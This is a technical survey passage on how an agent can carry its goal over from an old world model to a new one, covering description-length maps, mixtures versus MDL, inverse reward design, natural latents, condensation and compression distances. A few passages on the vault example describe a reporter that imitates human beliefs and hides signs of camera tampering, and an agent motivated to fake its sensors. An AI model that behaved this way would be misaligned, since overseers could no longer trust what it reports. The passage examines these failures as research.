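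Christiano and colleagues show that the indirect map also leaves statistical traces. Suppose a certain kind of plan has a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and, independently, a 1% chance of keeping the diamond safe. The camera then shows a diamond about half the time. People who don't know how the tampering works might consider the two explanations equally likely, so the indirect map reports a 25% chance of each and a 0.5% chance of both. If the events were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. We could penalise reporters for such negative correlations, but a human simulator could adjust its answers to hide them. The adjustment might take about the same number of bits however large the predictor is, in which case the direct translator would still be longer than the human simulator for a large enough predictor.

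### Scoring a map by a human prior

All these attempts measure simplicity with a code that nobody chose to fit human concepts. *Learning the prior*, an earlier proposal by Christiano, replaces that code with people's judgement of what is plausible. *Notes on Learning the Prior* traces this proposal to Christiano's view that neural networks use the "wrong universal prior, one that fails to really capture our beliefs".

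*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains a simplified version with pictures of dogs. Every husky in the labelled pictures stands on snow, but some in the unlabelled pictures stand on grass. A network may learn that a picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. This rule fits all the labelled pictures, but people would find it more plausible that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

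Instead of training a network to label the pictures directly, we look for the instructions z that maximise

log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z).

P_H(z) is how plausible people find the instructions z, and P_H(y | x, z) is the probability they would give to label y for picture x if they followed z. The sum runs over the labelled pictures. People then use the best z to label a sample of the new pictures, and a network learns to imitate their labelling. Because people can't state such probabilities reliably, Barnes suggests asking them which of two options is more plausible and training models to predict their judgements.

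Reversing the signs and taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into a two-part code in which the human prior sets the length of the first part. Suppose the wrong rule, about white pixels, takes 10 bits in the network's code and 40 under the human prior, while the right rule, about fluffy dogs, takes 60 and 15. Both rules fit the labelled pictures equally well, so the wrong rule has the shorter total by 50 bits in the network's code, and switching to the human prior makes the right rule shorter by 25 bits.

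To apply this to maps, we could let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts represent, such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears". The notes are then a map from the network's states to human concepts. People would reject notes that don't fit the network's structure. For example, if a neuron labeled "husky" responds to a snow detector but not to ears or fur, they can see that the label is probably wrong. Under this prior, the intended map no longer has to be short, but it does have to look plausible to people who examine it, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

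This works less well when people can't understand the best z. Describing everything a vision network knows would take an extremely long text, and it's even harder to see how to explain protein folding this way. Christiano and colleagues give the example of instructions that amount to "run this physics simulation". People could check that the simulation predicts well, but they would still need a map to learn from it whether the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues conclude that imitative generalisation doesn't solve the problem by itself, though it may help when combined with other penalties.

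Lang and Forré's 2025 work, described in the previous section, suggests another use for the indirect map. Suppose people give a high score to a vault with a faked picture. An agent that knows they believed the diamond was safe can treat the score as evidence that they value a safe diamond rather than the fake. The indirect map describes exactly these beliefs, so the agent could use it to interpret people's feedback and use the full detail of M1 to evaluate its plans. The intended map's length would then no longer put it at a disadvantage, because nobody has to state it. But if people believe the diamond is safe in every example they score, their feedback can't show how much worse a theft would be.

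## Averaging over candidate maps or committing to the shortest

So far the agent has adopted the single map with the shortest total description length. It could instead keep all the candidates and give each one a weight that halves with every extra bit:

w(φ) = 2^(−L(φ)) / Σ 2^(−L(φ')),

where the sum runs over every candidate φ'. The agent can then value a new state by its average utility over the maps, so a lead of half a bit no longer decides everything.

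### The mixture code

The same weights give us a code for M1. A two-part code sets aside a codeword for M1 under every map, although Bob needs only one of them. If we add up the probabilities that correspond to these codewords, we get a single probability for M1 and a code length of

−log2 Σ 2^(−L(φ)).

The code that averages over the candidates is never longer than the best two-part code, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term. Grünwald notes that it is strictly shorter whenever more than one hypothesis gives the data a positive probability. With k candidates, the saving is at most log2 k bits.

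In our original code for the corridor, each end merge takes 20.27 bits and each inner merge takes 20.71. The mixture of the four takes 18.47 bits, which is 1.80 fewer than an end merge alone and close to the largest possible saving of two bits. Each end merge has a weight of 0.287 in the mixture, and each inner merge has a weight of 0.213.

All four maps send new square 5 to the old goal square, but only one also sends square 4 there. The averaged utility is therefore 1 at square 5, 0.287 at square 4 and 0 elsewhere. An agent that commits to one of the tied end merges might pick the one that makes it indifferent between squares 4 and 5, but an agent that averages always prefers square 5.

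The code still matters, though less than before. The utility of square 4 falls to 0.029 with the assumed error rates that favoured the inner merges by 4.04 bits, and rises to 0.487 if we exchange the two rates. Square 5 remains the best square under all three codes, but a penalty of 0.8 for the last step would make the agent's choice depend on the code. Before the penalty, the step gains 0.713 under the original code, so the agent stops at square 4, but it gains 0.971 with the first pair of error rates, so the agent walks on to square 5.

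Averaging also gives little weight to a map that is clearly longer than its rivals. In the earlier example, the intended map made the total at least 7,000 bits longer than the indirect map did, so averaging gives practically the same result as committing to the indirect map.

### The mixture as a random map

The average of our four maps is a random map of the kind de Blanc allows:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
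|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0.287 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 0.713 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.713 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.287 | 1 |

The middle column nearly matches de Blanc's best result, but his map sends each of squares 2 and 4 to a single old square. His sensor term would add about 0.49 bits for each of those two squares in our table, because each has a 29% chance of predicting the wrong reading.

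Composing U with this table gives the same averaged utility as before, but the table leaves out which squares go together. Suppose the agent stands on square 4 for 100 steps. Under the mixture, there is a 29% chance that every step counts as reaching the goal and a 71% chance that none does. If we instead read the table as drawing an old square again at each step, about 29 of the steps count. The expected total is the same, but a cautious agent might treat the two cases differently.

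### How averaging helps prediction

In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Poland and Hutter (2005) compare mixtures with two-part MDL for predicting a sequence one symbol at a time. They assume that one of the hypotheses generated the sequence. Solomonoff showed that if this hypothesis has weight w, the mixture's expected squared errors add up to at most ln(1/w), however long the sequence. The bounds for MDL are between 2 and 32 times 1/w, depending on the version of MDL. For a 20-bit hypothesis, ln(1/w) is about 14 and 1/w is about a million.

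One of their examples shows how the gap arises. It has 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight. The true one predicts 1s forever, and each of the others predicts a permanent switch to 0s at a different one of the first 1,023 steps. One version of MDL compares the shortest description of the sequence continued with a 1 to the shortest description of it continued with a 0. At each of these steps, exactly one hypothesis predicts that the switch happens now, and describing it takes ten bits, the same as describing any hypothesis that predicts another 1. MDL therefore gives each symbol a probability of one half at all 1,023 steps, for a total squared error of 511.5. The mixture takes into account how many hypotheses predict each symbol, so its total error is only about 1.3.

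The gap between MDL and the mixture is sometimes harmless. When the hypotheses are coins with different biases, MDL's total error can still be on the order of 1/w, but it may consist of tiny, steadily shrinking errors, which Poland and Hutter consider tolerable in practice. Mixtures also tend to need more computation. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* describes MDL as a common approximation when we can't compute the mixture.

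An agent that has adopted M1 doesn't need a map to predict, so these bounds are not a direct reason to average over maps. But the corridor has a parallel to the example. Three of the four maps give square 4 no utility, and together they have 71% of the weight, although none of them has a shorter total than the fourth, which gives it some utility.

### When no candidate is right

In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford prove that MDL and mixtures can both fail, even with unlimited data, if none of the hypotheses is true. Their construction contains one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones.

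Suppose the good classifier gets 20% of examples wrong, and each bad one gets 35% wrong. The bad ones are always right on the 30% of examples that are easy, and guess independently on the rest. Among 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard, and roughly one bad classifier in 2^7,000 guesses all of them correctly. Naming the first such classifier takes about 7,000 bits, and there are then no mistakes to encode. The good classifier is easy to name, but encoding its mistakes takes about 7,220 bits. MDL therefore picks the lucky classifier, which will get 35% of new examples wrong. More examples don't help, because both totals grow in proportion to the number of examples.

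Averaging doesn't help either. If the bad classifiers guess wrong slightly more than half the time on hard examples, nearly all the mixture's weight still goes to bad classifiers that have been lucky so far. All the hypotheses are false, because each one gives its classifier the same chance of being wrong on every example, and here some examples are recognisably harder.

Grünwald and Langford prove that a different rule does find the best classifier eventually. It minimises

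observed error rate + √((ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m),

where P is the classifier's prior probability and m is the number of examples. In our example, the lucky classifier scores about 0.49 and the good one about 0.22, so the rule picks the good one. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) reports similar failures in ordinary linear regression. There, MDL can choose very bad models from a finite set even when the sample is fairly large. One remedy is to multiply the length of the second part of the code by a factor learned from the data.

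Agents change models because the old one was wrong, so there may be no map that makes M0's predictions correct. Each of our four maps for the corridor needs exceptions. Four maps are too few for a wrong one to gain a high weight by luck, but a code that allows every program as a map has infinitely many candidates. Grünwald and Langford's theorem is about classifiers, but it gives us a reason not to assume that a map with a high weight is close to the intended one.

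### Utilities that need a common scale

Evidence can't change the relative weights of maps that make the same predictions. In the example of the lamp in the closed cupboard, each of three maps treats a different new state as "off". Weighting the maps equally gives every state an average utility of 2/3, so the agent has no reason to press the button. If it committed to one map at random, it would have a definite goal, but probably the wrong one.

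Unlike probabilities, utilities can also differ enormously in size. A map that is d bits longer than the best one can dominate the average if the differences in utility under it are more than 2^d times as large. Suppose one old state has utility 1,000,000 and all the others lie between 0 and 1. A map 13 bits longer than the best has 1/8,192 of its weight. If the longer map sends some easily reached new state to the valuable old one, it adds about 122 times as much to that state's average utility as a utility of 1 under the best map would. The agent would then pursue that state, although the best map gives it no reason to.

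If U is unbounded, the average may not exist. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, when weights are based on program length, the expected value of a computable utility function converges only if the function is bounded. Short programs can describe hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their weights shrink. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion for utility functions of an agent's perceptions, and suggests that using a bounded function may be the simplest fix.

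A bounded utility function may still have no best policy. For example, suppose pressing a button for the first time at step t has utility 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it has utility 0. Delaying the press by one step always increases utility, but never pressing gives the lowest utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excludes such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous.

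Candidate maps all use the same U, so they at least start with a common scale. An agent that averages over separately learned utility functions has to create a common scale. Philosophers face this problem when they are uncertain which moral theory is right. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* gives the example of a theory that multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. With 10,000 people, this theory would determine the decision even if its probability were one in a trillion.

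A common response is to rescale the functions so that some measure of their spread is equal. For the corridor, we can rescale the four translated utility functions, average them with the original weights, and then set square 5 to 1:

| Measure made equal | Utility of square 4 |
|---|---|
| Range | 0.287 |
| Maximum minus mean | 0.350 |
| Variance | 0.248 |
| Mean distance from the median | 0.168 |

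*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for normalizing utility functions by their variance, on the grounds that equally probable theories should have an "equal say". If we treat a utility function over n options as a point in n-dimensional space, the functions that value all options equally form a line. A function's standard deviation is proportional to its distance from this line, so functions with equal variance are equally far from indifference.

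Equalising the range instead gives too much influence to theories that divide options into just two groups. The paper's example is Sophie, who gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids all lies and 99% to a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If both theories have the same range, she must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

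But variance depends on how finely we divide the options. If the agent finds that square 1 is really six indistinguishable squares, the utility of square 4 falls from 0.248 to 0.232, though nothing has changed at that end of the corridor. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes this kind of sensitivity as a major concern, and the problem is worse for an agent whose new models keep adding detail. The range, unlike the variance, doesn't change when we add copies of an option.

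The case for rescaling to give each map equal influence is weak. The maps are competing translations of one goal, so if little is at stake under one of them, there is no obvious reason to magnify those stakes. Keeping U's own scale and bounding U seems better. Rescaling makes more sense for functions the agent has learned separately.

### Cautious planning

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. Any reward for lava would have led to the same behaviour in the tests, so the robot considers many values for that reward plausible. Our agent is in much the same position when several maps make the same predictions.

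Averaging over these reward functions is equivalent to planning with their mean, which ignores how much they disagree. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample some of the plausible functions and choose the path whose lowest reward across the samples is highest. In simulations, a robot that planned this way entered the lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. The same caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

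If we take the lowest utility over the four maps of the corridor, square 5 gets 1 and every other square gets 0. De Blanc prefers this answer, which doesn't depend on the weights but does depend on which maps are on the list. As with the lamp, adding the reversed map brings every square down to 0. Taking the lowest utility also can't easily help when the intended map is 7,000 bits longer than the indirect one, because a list long enough to include the intended map would also include countless reversals.

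The agent can take the worst case once for the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose both ends of the corridor look alike, so the agent can't tell the intended map from its mirror image. If it spends 50 steps at each end, it is at the goal for 50 steps under either map, so the worst case for the whole path is 50. The worst case at each step is 0, because one of the two maps always puts the agent at the wrong end. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version more robust in their tests, probably because a single sampled function then needs to capture the worst case for only one type of terrain.

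Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Adding a different constant to each candidate utility function doesn't change how the average ranks the options, but it may change how the worst case ranks them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, including the robot's starting state, and got the best results with typical behaviour in the training environment. This problem doesn't arise when the candidate maps all translate a single U, because adding a constant to U shifts all the translated functions equally.

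### Asking about the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to correcting a wrong objective. We can estimate a question's value by comparing the agent's expected utility with and without the answer. In the ordinary corridor with a free last step, asking whether square 4 counts as the goal has no value, because square 5 is at least as good as square 4 under every map.

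If the last step lowers utility by 0.8, an agent that doesn't ask does best by stopping at square 4, for an expected utility of 0.287. If it asks first, it has a 28.7% chance of learning that square 4 is good enough, which gives it a utility of 1. Otherwise it walks on and gets 0.2. Asking therefore raises its expected utility to 0.430, a gain of 0.143. Under the second code, the gain is only 0.023, so the code also affects whether the agent bothers to ask.

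The answer is worth much more in the corridor with identical ends. If the intended map and its mirror image have equal weights, each end has an averaged utility of 0.5, and the answer raises this to 1. The agent can't describe either end in terms of its readings, but it could walk to one end and ask the designers whether that is the one they meant.

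## Conditions under which separately learned models must share concepts

So far we have taken the two models as given and looked for the best map between them. We could instead ask which concepts of the old model must reappear in any new model that explains the same observations. If the agent's goal used only such concepts, the agent wouldn't need a rule for choosing between maps.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when the latent variable in one model, M0, must be a function of the latent variable in another, M1, whatever latent M1 uses. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Both models give the same probabilities to two observables, X1 and X2, such as readings from two different places, and each model's latent accounts for any connection between X1 and X2. The models may otherwise be completely different.

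### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable *mediates* between X1 and X2 if X1 and X2 are independent once we know its value. It is *redundant* if we can work out its value from either X1 or X2 alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Measuring any one region gives the temperature of the whole almost exactly. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives us practically no information about the motion in a distant one.

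For example, suppose two sensors watch the lamp from opposite sides, and we read both at a random moment after many presses. The two-state M0 and the three-state M1 both predict that the readings always match and are "lit" two-thirds of the time. M0's variable "on or off" is an exact natural latent, because either sensor reveals it and its value determines both readings.

The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. If we fix the mediator's value, X1 and X2 become independent. We can compute the redundant variable from either one, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so each value of the mediator corresponds to only one value of the redundant variable.

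M1's state mediates between the two sensors, so it must determine whether the lamp is on. Only the natural map, which maps both dim and bright to "on", does this correctly, and we found it without computing description lengths. If both models have a natural latent over the same observables, the theorem applies in both directions, so each latent is a function of the other.

Redundancy is also necessary. X1 is a mediator, because X2 adds no information about X1 once X1 is known. X2 is a mediator for the same reason. A new model could use either one as its latent, so a latent that is a function of every possible mediator must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is what redundancy requires.

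### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real observables usually leave some doubt about a latent variable. Let H(Λ'|X1) be the average number of bits needed to state Λ' when we know X1, and I(X1;X2|Λ) the number of bits that X1 still gives us about X2 when we know Λ. If Λ roughly mediates and Λ' is roughly redundant, then

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2).

Given Λ, the information X1 provides about Λ' is at most the information it provides about X2, plus the uncertainty about Λ' that remains once X2 is known. Adding the uncertainty about Λ' that remains once X1 is known gives the bound.

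In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own majority exactly, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of doubt about it. Their general bound counts the larger redundancy error twice, so it limits the doubt about the first majority, given the bias, to about 0.12 bits. Counting the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual doubt is about 0.041 bits, most of it from coins whose bias is within 0.03 of one half.

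*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether a low remaining entropy means that some function gives the right value with high probability. This is true for variables with finitely many values, because the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the remaining entropy in bits. So if we know the bias of Carol's coin, we can guess the first majority with at most a 3% chance of error.

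The exact bias isn't redundant, because no batch of flips reveals it exactly. A looser test measures how many bits one batch adds about the latent when we already have the other. For Carol's coin, each batch adds about half a bit. Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for every latent, some function of the observables has a total error under the strict test at most 1,771 times the latent's total error under the loose one. Readers soon reduced the factor to 96 and showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95.

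Even a factor of 96 gives no useful guarantee for Carol's coin. The bias has a total error of about one bit, so its counterpart could have an error of up to about 96 bits. But the two batches share only about 3.9 bits, so a constant, which carries no information, has an error of about 3.9 bits.

### The description-length version

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) carries these results over from probabilities to programs. The data are now particular strings. Each agent splits its description of them into a part shared by all the strings and a separate remainder for each string, which we can think of as noise. The mediation condition is that the shared part and all the remainders together are nearly the shortest description of the whole data set. The redundancy condition is that the shared part and any one remainder together are nearly the shortest description of that remainder's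 string.

Suppose two strings begin with the same 5,000 random bits, and each continues with 5,000 random bits of its own. Ignoring small terms, some possible shared parts are:

| Shared part | Bits for both strings | Bits for one string |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| The first 2,000 common bits | 18,000 | 10,000 |
| All 5,000 common bits | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Both strings in full | 15,000 | 15,000 |

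Only the 5,000 common bits reach the minimum in both columns. If we looked only at the total for both strings, a shared part containing everything would do equally well, much as the constant map did when we allowed unrestricted programs.

By the theorem, if one shared part satisfies the mediation condition and another satisfies the redundancy condition, a short program computes the second from the first. The program's length is bounded by the errors in the two conditions plus a logarithmic term. If both shared parts satisfy both conditions, short programs convert each into the other.

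In the story the title refers to, a customer in a foreign bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender checks by pointing at a picture on the menu. If the customer meant blue drinks and the bartender was thinking of drinks with 10% alcohol, the customer might get a pink one. Suppose the drinks fall into groups, each with its own natural latent, and drinks from different groups share no information. There is only one such grouping, because two drinks belong together exactly when they share information. The customer and the bartender will both find it if they look for this kind of structure.

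The result requires the customer and bartender to use the same universal machine and the same background knowledge. If they used different machines, the errors could grow by the length of an interpreter. Without background knowledge, all the drinks might fall into one group because they share information about how liquids behave. The customer and bartender must also have divided the scene into the same individual drinks, and have seen all of them, which *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* calls its "most egregious simplification". They also can't compute whether a description is nearly the shortest. The short program that converts one shared part into the other may not work for an agent's other possible states.

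### Factoring several world models together

Both versions of natural latents need someone to divide the data into parts first. A related proposal is to look for shared parts inside the world models themselves by describing several models together.

Suppose two models make predictions about strawberries. One takes 4,000 bits to describe and the other 4,500, but describing both together takes only 5,500. The proposal is to write each model as a chain of functions whose lengths, counting shared functions once, add up to 5,500 bits. For example, a 3,000-bit function might turn what the agents see into beliefs about strawberries. A 1,000-bit function derives the first model's predictions from these beliefs, and a 1,500-bit function derives the second's. The 3,000-bit function is the models' shared concept. With more models, the functions form a network in which they pass their results to one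 another.

The joint complexity doesn't single out this division. A 5,500-bit function could compute both models' predictions, and each model would then need only a few more bits to select its own, so everything would count as shared. We could rule this out with a redundancy condition that requires each chain to be nearly the shortest description of its own model. The chain for the first model takes the minimum of 4,000 bits with the strawberry function, but about 5,500 with the function that computes everything.

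### Condensation

Two models may share many concepts, each relevant to different observations. To handle this, Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation scores a description by how much of it we need to read to answer questions, rather than by its total length.

Demski's review of the theory, *Condensation* (2025), compares it to an information desk where clerks keep notebooks, each labeled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook labeled with any of them, and the less text fetched in total, the better. Differential equations help to answer questions about both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so they should have their own notebook with both labels. If each subject's notebook explained them separately, the clerk would fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asked about both subjects.

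Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog", or "hammer" or "saw", with equal chances. The data contain four bits, one for the topic and one for the choice of each word. Including the option of a single notebook, the costs in bits are:

| How we store the data | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
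|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Topic labelled for words 2 and 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic labelled for all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Minimising the total length uses only the last column, where the single notebook ties with the correctly labelled topic. Questions about one or two words break the tie.

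In the probabilistic version, the notebooks are latent variables, and the labels show which observables each one contributes to. The *conditioned score* of a set of observables is the sum of the entropies of all latents that contribute to any of them. Each entropy is conditioned on the latents with wider labels, because the clerk has already fetched those. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the observables, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set. Eisenstat proves that a condensation is perfect exactly when each observable determines every latent that contributes to it and the latents depend on one another only through latents with wider labels.

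### The objectivity theorem

Suppose two models are perfect condensations of the same observables. For any set of these observables, each model has a collection of latents that contribute to every member of the set. Eisenstat proves that the two collections are functions of each other. The models may still divide the information differently between wide and narrow labels.

The objectivity theorem extends this to imperfect condensations. Let Z be a latent of the second model, and choose k groups of observables, B1 to Bk. From the first model, keep only the latents that contribute to at least one observable in every group, and call them Y*. The bound then has the form

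H(Z|Y*) ≤ H(Z|B1) + ... + H(Z|Bk) + m,

where m is a sum of k − 1 mutual-information terms. These terms are zero if the first model's latents have the independence that a perfect condensation requires. For k = 2, this is essentially the earlier bound for a mediator and a redundant variable, and adding another group repeats the same step.

In the example with three words, let Z be the second model's topic, B1 the first word and B2 the second. In the first model, the topic is the only latent that contributes to both words. Either word alone determines Z, and the remaining latents are independent, so the right-hand side is zero. The first model's topic therefore determines the second's.

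We can choose the groups freely. Adding a group can remove unwanted latents from Y*, but it also adds error terms. According to *Research directions in condensation* (2026), the total error stays small if there are not too many latents, we can recover each latent from a large enough sample of the observables it contributes to, and the independence holds approximately. If any two latents in each model also contribute to sufficiently different observables, the latents of the two models match one to one. Without this last condition, a small set of latents in one model still determines each latent in the other.

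The latents of two models may not match one-to-one. For example, suppose two agents each divide a random walk into shorter and shorter intervals and use the positions at the dividing points as latents. If they divide it at different points, no latent in one model equals a latent in the other. But a few nearby positions in one model are enough to estimate a position in the other quite well.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensations. We can turn a natural latent into a condensation by treating it as a latent that contributes to every observable, then adding a separate latent for each observable alone. This at most doubles the error. Conversely, if we start with a good condensation and combine all the latents that contribute to more than one observable,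 we get a weaker kind of natural latent. We can recover it from all the observables but one, though not necessarily from each of them alone.

Condensation is harder to express in terms of program lengths. Suppose 70% of the bits in a long random string are 1s. We would like to record this percentage in one notebook and each bit in a notebook of its own. But as *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* points out, a notebook can't hold less than one bit. The notebooks for a 1,000-bit string therefore need 1,000 bits, although the string can be compressed to about 881, so recording the percentage saves nothing. Demski's *Condensation and relevance* (2026) suggests letting symbols have different lengths, so that a 1 would take about 0.51 bits and a 0 about 1.74.

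Kirchner computed condensation scores for features extracted from small language models. A method that looks for rare yes-or-no features scored better when the text contained such features, and a different method scored better when the shared concept was a choice among 50 words. Kirchner did not test the central claim of the objectivity theorem, that two good condensations agree.

### When no natural latent exists

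Suppose X1 and X2 are fair coin flips that agree 90% of the time. Used as a latent, X1 mediates exactly between the flips, but knowing X2 still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. A constant latent is exactly redundant, but leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information between the flips. Neither is close to being a natural latent. If one model uses X1 as its latent and another uses X2, each latent fully accounts for the dependence between the flips, but the two latents differ 10% of the time.

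Three observables can follow an exact rule and still have no good condensation. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let X3 be 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of these observables determine the third, so each pair contains two bits of information, as do all three together. Each observable alone contains one bit. A perfect condensation would need one bit in the latent for each of the three pairs, or three bits in total. To reduce the total to two, the latent shared by all three observables would have to contain minus one bit, which is impossible.

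### Models whose predictions differ

An agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts better than the old one, so the two models won't agree on every observable. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only on X1 and X2, so the agent could look for observables that the old model already predicted well. In the two-sensor example, the old model was right about simultaneous readings but wrong about the order in which readings follow each other.

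Two agents whose predictions approximately agree may still not share concepts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output equals the input, but assigns probability 2^−50 to the output being unrelated noise. A second agent reverses these probabilities. The first agent's natural latent is the whole message, and the second's is empty. Both latents satisfy the two conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. The divergence between the agents' predictions is only about 50 bits, but their latents differ by a million bits.

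Fifty bits correspond to odds of about 10^15 to 1, so it isn't surprising that the agents use different concepts. But the example shows that the divergence between two models' predictions doesn't by itself bound the difference between their latents. A partial remedy is to construct the latent by redrawing each observable at random given the others. The agents then still disagree about which values of the latent are likely, but in this example they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the data. The general bound for this construction gets worse as the number of observables grows.

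### When the goal is not a shared concept

A concept can matter to the designers without being a natural latent. If the lamp is in the closed cupboard, both sensors always read "dark", so the only redundant variables are constants. The theorem then places no restriction on which of M1's states count as "on". In the corridor with identical ends, we can't tell from a single reading which end the agent is at, so the location of the goal isn't redundant either.

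The vault with the diamond shows a different problem. Suppose two cameras watch the vault, and a faked picture makes both show a diamond. As before, the diamond is safe 90% of the time, visibly missing 9.9% of the time, and missing behind a faked picture 0.1% of the time. "The cameras show a diamond" is an exact natural latent over the two cameras, and "the diamond is safe" is almost one. Either camera leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is safe, and once we know whether it is, one camera gives only 0.008 bits of information about the other.

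The theorem correctly implies that each variable almost determines the other, since they differ only one time in a thousand. But an agent that used the wrong variable would have a reason to bring about the case in which they differ.

Even if we replace one camera with a scale that the thief can't fool, choosing the latent with the smaller error still selects "the camera shows a diamond" over "the diamond is safe." "The camera shows a diamond" has a total error of 0.008 bits, because the scale leaves a little doubt about what the camera shows. "The diamond is safe" has a total error of 0.011 bits, because the camera leaves slightly more doubt about the diamond itself.

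## Measuring description length with real compressors

To use any of these rules on models too large to count by hand, an agent has to replace K with something it can compute, usually C(x), the compressed size of x. C(x) plus the length of the decompressor is an upper bound on K(x), so this sum can only overestimate the complexity of x. The error can be huge. For example, an ordinary compressor can save almost nothing on the first million binary digits of π, even though a short program can print them.

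Most of our rules also need conditional complexities, and programs like gzip take only one input. By the chain rule, K(y|x) is about K(xy) − K(x), where xy is x followed by y, so people estimate it with the compressed lengths C(xy) − C(x). Each compressed length is an upper bound on the corresponding complexity, but their difference can be above or below K(y|x). Suppose the true complexities are 300 kilobytes for x and 600 for xy, so K(y|x) is about 300. A compressor that compresses x to 400 and xy to 650 gives an estimate of 250, which is too low, while one that compresses them to 310 and 690 gives 380, which is too high. The estimate can even be negative, which a true conditional complexity never is. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a compressor called PPMd and, in one of its measures, sets negative estimates to zero.

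### The normalised compression distance

Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2005), in *Clustering by Compression*, put compressed sizes into the formula for the normalised information distance. The result is the normalised compression distance:

NCD(x,y) = (C(xy) − a) / b,

where a is the smaller of the two separate compressed sizes, C(x) and C(y), and b is the larger.

If file x compresses to 400 kilobytes, file y to 500, and the two joined to 650, the distance is (650 − 400)/500 = 0.5. If the files had nothing in common, the joined file would compress to 900 kilobytes and the distance would be 1.

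Cilibrasi and Vitányi prove that the NCD is a metric, up to small errors, if the compressor is "normal". A normal compressor compresses two copies of a file to the same size as one, never produces a smaller output when a second file is added, and gives the same size whichever order the two files are in. It also satisfies C(xy) + C(z) ≤ C(xz) + C(yz), which gives the triangle inequality.

Cilibrasi and Vitányi's experiments used no knowledge of the subject matter. The method built a family tree from the mitochondrial genomes of 24 species that agreed with the accepted biology. It sorted 36 pieces of pop, jazz and classical music into their genres with six errors. But it grouped works of Russian literature in English translation partly by translator. They warn that the main similarity between two files may not be the one we have in mind.

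They also point out that a better compressor may give a worse distance. Suppose the true complexities in our example are 250, 350 and 425 kilobytes, which also give a distance of 0.5. A compressor that reduces the files to 300, 400 and 600 kilobytes is closer to all three true values, but gives a distance of 0.75. They hadn't noticed this effect in their experiments.

*Normalized Information Distance is Not Semicomputable* (2010) proves that no program can approach the normalised information distance from above, as we can with K, or from below. Bauwens and Blinnikov (2020), in *The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated*, give a short proof that it cannot be approached from below. Suppose a program could produce estimates that rise towards the true distance. For any large n, it could search the pairs of n-bit strings until its estimate for one pair passed 1/2.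 But then a short program could take either string, repeat the search and print the other, so their true distance would be far below 1/2.

Bauwens and Blinnikov also show that a procedure that only lowers its estimate can't guarantee a final error below any fixed limit smaller than 1/2. On a suitable reference machine, answering 0.5 for every pair would achieve an error of 1/2.

### Files longer than the compressor's memory

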